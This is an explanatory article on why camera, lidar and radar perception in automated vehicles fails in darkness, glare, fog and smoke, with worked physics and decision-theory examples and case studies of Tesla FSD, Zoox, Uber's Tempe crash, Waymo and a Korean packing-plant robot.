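Object detectors also make mistakes about objects that are common in their training data. At dusk, in fog or in front of a low sun, the pixels and laser echoes from a pedestrian can differ so much from the training examples that the detector returns another class, or no box at all. In learning theory, this is mostly covariate shift. The physical causes differ between sensors, so fog that hides a person from a camera may hardly affect a radar.

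Sensor noise, weather and light usually cause wrong labels without anything in the car breaking. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics but not working components that fail to interpret their surroundings. Another standard, ISO/PAS 21448, covers such performance limits. It applies to a camera pointed at the sun, because the image is useless even though every part works as designed.

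### Cameras in the dark, in glare and in fog

A pixel measures light by counting photons during a short exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies even when the scene does not. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is √N, and

signal / noise = N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight has noise of 1 per cent. On a dark street it might collect 100, which gives noise of 10 per cent before the camera's electronics add their own.

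Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 10 per cent less light than the wall behind it. By day, a coat pixel and a wall pixel differ by 1,000 photons on average, with noise of about 138 in that difference, so the edge of the coat is obvious. At night they differ by 10 photons with noise of about 14, so the edge is almost undetectable from a single pair of pixels. Averaging over many pixels helps because the noise in the average falls with the square root of their number. A coat that covers 400 pixels stands out clearly even at night, but a hand that covers four does not. Darkness therefore hides small details first, including every part of a distant pedestrian.

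A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the image. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second has a camera with 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree view, a person standing 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the image at about 510 pixels per second. A 2-millisecond exposure blurs the person over one pixel, while a 30-millisecond exposure blurs them over 15 pixels, about a quarter of their width.

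Too much light is also a problem. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and above that limit it returns the same maximum value however bright the scene is. If a white lorry and the bright sky behind it both exceed the limit, the boundary between them disappears from the image and later processing cannot restore it. Sunlight that scatters inside the lens also brightens the dark parts of the image and lowers their contrast. Many car cameras combine long and short exposures to capture scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, but a low sun can exceed the pixels' limit even in the short exposure.

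Fog takes light away and adds light of its own. Droplets scatter some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into its path, so distant things fade into a uniform grey. The standard formula for the remaining contrast at distance d is

C(d) = C₀ · exp(−αd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and α, the extinction coefficient, is the rate at which fog removes light from a beam. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the light remains. That makes it about 3/α, so an α of 0.03 per metre means a visibility of 100 metres. A pedestrian 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, of the clear-air contrast.

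### A laser pulse in fog

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't hurt it and glare hurts it much less than it hurts a camera. But its pulse has to cross the fog twice. For an object larger than the beam, the strength of the echo from distance R is roughly

P(R) ∝ ρ · exp(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the share of the light that the object reflects. The 1/R² comes from the spreading of the reflected light and applies in clear air too. The exponential is the loss due to fog. With α = 0.03 and R = 50 metres, the exponent is −2 × 0.03 × 50 = −3, and exp(−3) is about 0.05. The echo has 5 per cent of its clear-air strength.

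| Distance | Camera contrast left (light crosses the fog once) | Lidar echo left (light crosses it twice) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The lidar can still detect an echo at 5 per cent strength if it exceeds the weakest signal that the receiver can tell from noise. Suppose the lidar can detect a certain object at up to 150 metres in clear air. In the fog, the same object gives an echo as strong as that at the distance R where R · exp(0.03R) = 150, which is about 42 metres. At 15 metres per second, the car from the earlier braking calculation needs 15 metres to stop, so this range is enough. At 30 metres per second, it needs 60 metres and would hit a stationary object.

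Fog removes lidar points from some objects more than others. Dark clothing may reflect a tenth of the light while a road sign sends most of it straight back, so a person in black can disappear from the scan while the sign beside them still produces a strong echo. Even in clear air, a lidar that fires a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically puts only about 14 points on an adult 50 metres away. If fog removes ten of them, the detector has to recognise the person from the remaining four.

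Droplets, snowflakes and smoke particles also send back echoes. Those close to the car are troublesome because their echoes are stronger: an echo from 5 metres spreads out much less than one from 50. Snow tends to produce scattered single points, which software can filter out because real objects produce clusters. The same filter may delete the four points left on a distant pedestrian. A dense plume of smoke or exhaust does produce a cluster, and a detector trained only on clear scenes can mistake it for a solid object.

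### Radar in fog and among parked cars

Fog hardly affects automotive radar, which works at about 77 gigahertz, because its 3.9-millimetre waves are far longer than a fog droplet is wide. Lidar light has a wavelength of roughly a thousandth of a millimetre, smaller than most fog droplets, so they scatter it strongly. Heavy rain does weaken radar somewhat, since large raindrops approach its wavelength in size.

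The long wavelength also makes the picture coarse. An antenna of width D can separate two directions only if they differ by an angle of at least about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this angle is 0.039 radians (2.2 degrees), which spans almost 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A child standing beside a parked van may therefore merge with it into a single echo, and the van's metal reflects far more than the child.

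Radar measures speed directly, so a moving child can stand out. Stationary objects are harder to distinguish because bridges, manhole covers and guard rails all produce echoes with the same relative speed as the road. A radar that doesn't measure height cannot tell an overhead sign from a stopped lorry. A car that braked for every such echo would stop too often to be usable, so many driver-assistance systems have given stationary echoes little weight. This reduces false alarms but makes the systems miss some hazards. Newer imaging radars measure height and separate directions more finely than older radars, but less finely than lidar.

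### From a weaker signal to a wrong label

A detector recognises a pedestrian by combining features such as a head, legs and a typical outline. When these weaken, its raw scores change, and softmax turns the new scores into new shares. Suppose a detector chooses between pedestrian, post and background, and returns a box only if an object class has a share of at least 0.5. With made-up raw scores, the same person might produce these results:

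| What remains of the person | Raw scores (pedestrian, post, background) | Shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | Pedestrian |
| A faint outline | 1.8, 1, 1.5 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.34 | No box |
| An upright bar without visible limbs | 1, 2.5, 1 | 0.15, 0.69, 0.15 | Post |
| Almost nothing | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.69 | No box |

In the second row, the detector still ranks "pedestrian" first, and a threshold of 0.4 would have kept the detection. That threshold would also have accepted more shadows and bushes as pedestrians on clear days. In the third row, the detector returns a confident wrong answer, which changing the threshold will not correct. Mohseni and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence under distribution shift. A planner that relies on the confidence score would have no basis for slowing the vehicle.

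Near the threshold, small random changes determine the result, so the label flickers from frame to frame. Trackers commonly require several detections before they confirm an object, because single-frame detections are often spurious. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row and the camera takes 12 pictures a second. If the detector finds a person in 95 per cent of frames, the tracker confirms them after 3.3 frames on average. If it finds them in half the frames, the average is 14 frames. The car travels about 4 metres before confirmation in the first case and 17.5 metres in the second, a difference almost as long as its braking distance.

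This calculation treats the frames as independent. That is roughly right for photon noise, which varies randomly from frame to frame, but wrong for fog and glare, which persist across frames. A detector that finds half of all pedestrians in fog may therefore miss the other half in every frame.

### Measuring the damage

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection for image classification, and damaged each in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity. For each corruption c they divided a model's errors, added up over the severities s, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

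CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The average over all 15 corruptions was about 77 per cent for ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how much accuracy each network lost, relative to its clean performance, when the images were corrupted, and found almost no progress between the two generations.

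Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the same corruptions to object detection in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019). Standard detectors kept only 30 to 60 per cent of their original performance. On the Cityscapes street scenes, a widely used detector's average precision fell from about 36 on clean images to about 12 on corrupted ones. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the styles of artworks raised the score on corrupted images to about 17 without lowering the score on clean ones. The repainting destroys texture but keeps shapes, so the gain suggests that the detector had relied too much on texture, which noise and blur easily damage.

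Synthetic fog only roughly approximates real fog. ImageNet-C adds a cloudy pattern to the photograph without regard to distance, so it obscures a person 5 metres away as much as one 80 metres away. By the formula above, real fog of the same density would barely obscure the nearer person. ImageNet-C also consists of separate photographs, so it can't show whether an error would last long enough to cause a crash.

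Later work extended the method to lidar and to fusion, the combination of several sensors in one detector. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested 24 detectors under 27 types of corruption. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and detectors that fused lidar with cameras were more robust. Corruptions related to motion did the most harm across all the models, so motion is worth testing as well as fog and darkness. In *L4DR*, Huang and colleagues (2025) fused lidar with radar that also measures height, and reported an improvement of up to 20 per cent over lidar alone in simulated fog. This agrees with the physics, since fog affects radar the least of these sensors.

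Fusion doesn't always help, however. In the DriveOSS tests, adding a camera helped one lidar model recognise known classes in ordinary scenes but made it slightly worse at this in the separately recorded test scenes. Those scenes differed in location and content as well as weather, so the reversal can't be attributed to weather alone. It suggests that a network can come to depend on a sensor that is informative in the training data but less so elsewhere.

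These tests all concern unintentional damage to images. Researchers can also compute tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. Mohseni and colleagues class such deliberate attacks as a matter of security, not safety. An attacker searches for the worst possible change, so a network's resistance to fog is poor evidence that it can resist an attack.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

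Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the largest field case. This driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates under a human driver's supervision, using only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed a "degradation detection system" at the same time, meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

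The US regulator opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before it closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

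In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, NHTSA writes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system therefore failed to detect both the vehicle and the impairment of its cameras.

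The second failure matters because drivers need time to react and stop. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking and another 60 while braking, 105 metres in all. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a warning given only once an obstacle is visible comes too late, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. The other six presumably involved conditions or faults that the update did not address. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

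NHTSA cannot calculate a failure rate from nine crashes in a fleet of 3.2 million vehicles without knowing how far these cars have driven with FSD in fog, glare and dust, and how many crashes happened in those conditions. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The size of any undercount is not known outside the company.

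In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition that the vehicle cannot clear, which excludes ordinary rain, cleared by wipers, and darkness, cleared by headlights. NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object and classify one in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the degradation detector. That detector evidently learns from examples too, so it can miss a kind of haze that its training data lack, just as the object detector can miss a car in that haze.

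In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether any changes Tesla may have made to FSD since April 2023 to reduce braking for things that were not there also made it miss more real hazards. In a 2024 update, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This makes false alerts less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a correct one.

The agency's list also includes several of Tesla's public statements. In one, the company wrote that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and in another Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". These statements are hard to reconcile with a system designed to tell drivers when conditions are too poor for its cameras. A third post said that Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario,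 however rare. This is an induction from the amount of driving alone. Supporting it would require evidence that the recordings include enough of the rare scenarios, and that Tesla labelled them correctly and trained on them.

The answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its answer on false braking because the company needed more time to compile the supporting documents. The timeline in Digital Trends' October 2026 article *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists neither a recall nor a closure of the case.

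Tesla began rolling out version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software on 21 November, with a new vision component trained on millions of internet videos. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. Tesla gives no separate figure for fog or glare. It also says that the new version monitors the driver less strictly in the faster driving profiles, although the system relies on an attentive driver when its cameras fail.

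### A robotaxi in the smoke

A car that carries lidar and radar as well as cameras can also fail when the air is full of particles. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi with all three, belonging to Amazon's self-driving subsidiary Zoox, entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The firefighters had not yet placed cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. Nobody was hurt.

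On 7 July, Zoox decided to recall all 105 of its robotaxis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which the company filed the next day, states that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. As a temporary measure, Zoox strengthened its existing practice of keeping vehicles away from active fires. The amended report of 16 July adds that every affected vehicle had new software by 15 July. Zoox says it looked for similar events and found none.

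The cause is less clear, and the field for it is blank in both versions of the NHTSA form. The detector may have ignored the smoke and recognised the fire scene only from inside, or it may have found no obstacle at first and then mistaken dense smoke for something solid. Either fault would explain the late braking equally well. More examples of smoke might fix the first, while the second might require a better way to distinguish lidar echoes off particles from those off objects. The company describes its update as an enhancement of an "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, so its engineers had foreseen smoke but not covered this case.

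Smoke is also awkward to label. It has no firm edges, and a car can drive through it, so a planner that checks only for solid objects may treat the lane as clear. The right response depends on what the smoke may conceal. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), published on 17 July when Zoox announced the recall, notes that the top US car safety official had complained the previous week of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. The form gives the same risk, along with a crash, as the reason for the recall.

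### The dispute over camera-only sensing

Tesla's case for using only cameras rests on two arguments from Musk, both quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He argues that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain.

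The first argument sounds odd, because an extra measurement ought never to hurt. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 metre and a radar with an error of 5 metres, and the errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its error, and its own error is

σ = 1 / √(1/1² + 1/5²) ≈ 0.98 metres

which is slightly better than the camera alone. But a system that simply averages the two has an error of about 2.5 metres, much worse than if it had ignored the radar. Musk's claim can therefore be true of a particular system that weights its sensors badly. A coarse radar that keeps reporting bridges as obstacles is a plausible example.

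The right weights also change with the weather. If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres, the best combination has an error of 4.9 metres, and nearly all the information comes from the radar. Most driving takes place in clear air, so a company that judges radar by its average contribution will find it almost useless and remove the one sensor that still works when the camera fails. Average test scores hide rare objects for the same reason.

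As for the second argument, human eyes show that light alone carries enough information for most driving, but they don't show this for dense fog, where people crash too. People also notice when they can't see, and they slow down. FSD's degradation detection is suspected of failing to do this in the nine crashes. If Tesla's cars did it reliably, the comparison with humans would be much stronger, but a camera-only car would have to crawl or stop in fog.

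Low visibility has little effect on radar, but dense fog cuts the lidar echo from an object at 50 metres to a twentieth of its normal strength. Jalopnik, which asks why a car should be limited to human senses when better ones exist, therefore goes too far when it says that low visibility has little effect on "radar or lidar". Its claim does hold for lidar in sun glare, which is one of the three conditions in the Tesla case.

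快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting, repeats earlier accounts that Tesla engineers warned of rain and sunlight blinding the cameras and that Musk overruled them. It adds that he later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but said that no radar was good enough. An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company gave to NHTSA during the first stage of the investigation, may be stronger evidence than these second-hand accounts. The agency calls it "particularly relevant" to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, and has asked for all related messages and test records. The document's contents are not public, so we can't yet tell whether it supports the engineers' reported warnings.

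Tesla says it has a software remedy for glare. In an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the loss of performance. If this means that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed image, it could preserve faint differences that processing discards. It could not recover an edge between two pixels that have both reached their maximum value, and it would do little against dust or fog, which weaken the light before it reaches the camera.

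Tesla also cites its crash record, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 699,000 for the average US car. The figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features is about 2.1 million, which reduces FSD's advantage from at least sevenfold to about two and a half times. Senator Markey's office, in a 2026 letter, calls Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete. Even if the figures are accurate, they average over all weather, so a system could do very well on clear days and badly in fog and still have a good average, especially if cautious drivers switch it off when it is foggy.

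Tesla may be able to test the value of radar directly, because an update disabled the radar in some of its cars. The company could compare how those cars performed in fog before and after the update, allowing for other software changes. NHTSA has asked for any validation that Tesla carried out around that change specifically in reduced visibility. Such results would be better evidence of radar's value than either side's arguments from principle, though only for the fairly simple radar of that time.

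Adding sensors changes which conditions are dangerous, and every combination leaves some:

| Sensors | What they cover well | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Colour, signs, traffic lights and fine detail in good light | Darkness, glare, fog, dust and smoke |
| Cameras and radar | Distance and speed of vehicles, even in fog | People beside large metal objects, stationary obstacles in fog |
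| Cameras and lidar | Shape and distance by night and in glare | Dense fog, smoke and heavy snow, which impair both |
| Lidar and radar | Shape in clear air, vehicles in fog | Traffic lights, brake lights and the text of signs |
| All three | Most single conditions | Dense fog or smoke, where only the radar works well |

The last row describes most robotaxis other than Tesla's. In dense fog, such a car's radar can still pick up something large 60 metres ahead, but the car may not be able to tell a stopped lorry from an overhead sign, and it can't detect a red light at that distance. Fog makes the camera and lidar fail together, so a car that carries both still has to slow down until it can stop within the distance its remaining sensors cover. How much protection redundancy gives also depends on whether the sensors fail independently in other conditions.

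## What follows when a hazard is taken for something harmless?

A car that can't tell a stopped lorry from an overhead sign still has to brake or drive on. Braking for a sign jolts the passengers and frightens the driver behind, but driving into a lorry may kill people. Because a missed hazard usually does far more harm than a false alarm, a car should sometimes brake for an object that is almost certainly harmless.

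### The braking threshold

Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a real hazard. C_miss is the cost of driving on when it is one, and C_false is the cost of braking when it isn't. Driving on has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false. Braking is the better choice when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

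If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. It should therefore brake for an object that is 99.8 per cent likely to be harmless. A detector that passes on only its most probable class would label that object harmless, and the planner would not receive the 0.2 per cent probability of a hazard.

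A car that braked whenever its detector's score for "hazard" exceeded 0.001 would be impossible to use, because harmless objects far outnumber hazards. Suppose one object in 100,000 is a hazard, and the detector flags 99 per cent of hazards and 1 per cent of harmless objects. Out of ten million objects, it would flag 99 of the 100 hazards and about 100,000 harmless objects. The chance that a flagged object is a hazard is therefore about 0.00099, just under the threshold. Even if missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, an alarm is not quite enough reason to brake. If the car passes 1,000 objects an hour and brakes at every alarm, it will brake needlessly about ten times an hour to avoid about one hazard every 100 hours.

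The rarity of hazards is already included in p, so it doesn't change the threshold for p. It does change the score that corresponds to it. Suppose developers train a detector on equal numbers of hazards and harmless objects, and both look the same on the road as in training. If s is the detector's score and π is the share of hazards on the road, then

s / (1 − s) = p / (1 − p) · (1 − π) / π

With p at the threshold and π at 1 in 100,000, the right side is about 100, so s is about 0.99. In this example, a developer who accounts for the cost of a miss would therefore require a score of about 0.99 before the car brakes. The same requirement becomes dangerous where hazards are more common. Outside a school where one object in 1,000 is a hazard, the threshold should be about 0.5, and a car that still waits for 0.99 will brake too late or not at all.

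The calculation also requires calibrated scores, meaning that objects given a 0.001 probability of being hazards are hazards about one time in 1,000. Softmax scores often aren't calibrated. To check, engineers could collect 10,000 objects with that score, of which about ten, give or take three, should be hazards if the scores are calibrated. They can do this for ordinary streets, but hardly for every combination of weather, place and unfamiliar object.

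The harm from each error also varies with the situation. If a lorry is following closely, a needless stop could cause a serious crash. A miss might then be only ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 9 per cent.

A car can also slow down gently, rather than only driving on or braking hard. Suppose a needless hard stop does 1 unit of harm and missing a hazard does 1,000, while slowing gently does 0.05 if the object is harmless and reduces the harm from a real hazard to 400. The car should then drive on if the probability of a hazard is below about 0.008 per cent, slow down if it is between that and 0.24 per cent, and brake hard if it is higher. Slowing early does little harm and gives the sensors time to collect more evidence.

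### What needless braking has cost Tesla's drivers

If a car suddenly loses speed Δv and the driver behind slows by the same amount τ seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by Δv · τ. Tesla owners who complained of "phantom braking" typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour (16 to 32 km/h) on a fast road within one to three seconds. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres. A driver 60 metres behind has plenty of room, but one 10 metres behind may not.

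The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into these complaints in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. The inquiry covered about 416,000 cars at the start, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), and 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years by the end. The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), reports 25,900 incidents after the removal of duplicates, and no crashes or injuries. Many drivers reported sunny weather with shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

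The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and because complaints had fallen. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports 45 incidents for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

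These figures suggest that C_false is small for this kind of braking. If the 25,900 incidents were a random sample, a record of no crashes would rule out a crash rate above about 1 in 8,600 with 95 per cent confidence. They are not a random sample, but drivers who crashed were probably more likely to complain, so the true rate may be lower still. But all these cars had a driver who could press the accelerator, and a driverless car that stops dead on a motorway could do more harm.

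Uber's test cars provide weak evidence that needless braking leads to rear-end crashes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and that in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Human-driven cars get hit from behind too, so the count alone doesn't show that needless braking was to blame.

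Tesla's data also included some behaviour that coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This fits poorly with Musk's argument that radar made perception worse, although the timing is only weak evidence about the cause.

A company can reduce false alarms by improving recognition or by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes. Only the second method makes the car miss more hazards, but complaints fall with both, so a drop in complaints doesn't show which one the company used. NHTSA evidently had this in mind, because it asked Tesla whether less false braking had led to more missed hazards in a letter dated 2 July, the same day as the announcement that it had closed the braking case.

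### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's engineers had also worried about false alarms, and their solution contributed to the best-documented death in this field. At 9:58 p.m. on a Sunday, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with a human operator in the driver's seat. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

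The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response of the driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
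| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

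The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

The sensors had detected the woman more than 100 metres away, but Uber's system kept changing its classification of her. Whenever a classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. After each change, it therefore treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay where she was, even though her earlier positions showed her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

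When a label lasted long enough for the system to build up a history, the system made a different mistake. It generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so it predicted that the "vehicle", and later the "bicycle", would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, while the woman was walking across that lane.

The system labeled unknown objects "other." The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The system gave the woman this label several times, but the planner had no cautious response for unknown objects.

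The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The investigators link this to the lack of a crossing and write that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". They also write that the system could have predicted that a pedestrian away from a crossing would cross the road, but only if it had continuously detected the person and classified them as a pedestrian. Both statements can be true if the location influenced the classification, but the investigators don't explain how it would have.

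The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty. Under the rule for braking, a planner can act before the object is classified as a "vehicle" or "bicycle". If hitting a person is treated as 1,000 times worse than braking unnecessarily, assigning even a 1 per cent probability to the object being a person walking into the lane would have justified slowing down at least three seconds before the impact.

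Uber's system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back all emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the car braked up to its limits if it could still avoid the crash, and otherwise sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

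The system tracked the woman until the impact. Contrary to early press accounts, the record contains no step at which the software dismissed her as a false positive. Concern about false alarms was the reason for the one-second delay, which applied to every emergency, whatever the object was.

Rough estimates suggest that removing the braking delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds put the car about 50 metres from the woman when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. Within Uber's own braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. By the time the system declared an emergency, about 22 metres were left. Braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to only about 50 km/h, because the braking force could not build up quickly. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up to 20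 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h. The more important loss was the three or four seconds in which the system had detected her but predicted the wrong path.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensor performance, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

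The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, rather than the software. She was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone, and looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. These findings don't contradict the account of the software, because Uber relied on the operator to catch its system's mistakes, and both the operator and the system failed in the six seconds before the impact.

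This case is very strong evidence of what the software did, because the investigators had the car's data, a playback from its sensors, and video from inside and outside. It is much weaker evidence of why the labels were wrong. A person pushing a bicycle combines two common things, which makes a gap in the training data plausible, but the board doesn't report how many such examples the data included.

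### A utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. The Robot Report says the car was travelling at 8 miles per hour (13 km/h) and that the poles were level with the road, with no kerb in front of them. The crash damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless vehicles.

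In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to occur together. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

The car had therefore detected the pole. Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing, but judging by its name, it probably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate so that it doesn't stop for every leaf and plastic bag. But if the software rates hitting an object as preferable to avoiding it, the car will hit the object however certain the detection is, so an error in C_miss can do as much harm as an error in the label.

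It isn't clear why a pole received a low score. Poles usually stand behind a kerb that the map marks as a hard edge, so the car may rarely have needed the score to avoid one. If the training data also contained few poles in the roadway, this would be a coverage failure that the map had hidden until then. That is speculation, and the filing's cause field is blank. Waymo updated both the software and the map within about two weeks, so the absence of later collisions would not show which had caused this one.

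The account is fairly reliable on the sequence of events, because Waymo had the data and was reporting to its regulator. But Waymo was summarizing a failure of its own product, and the account includes no recorded scores or timeline that an outsider could check.

### A packing plant in Goseong

In the third case, on 7 November 2023, a robotic arm at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and was checking this one's sensors. Citing police through the Yonhap news agency, The Korea Times (2023) reported that the robot, which stacked boxes of peppers, appeared to have malfunctioned and identified him as a box.

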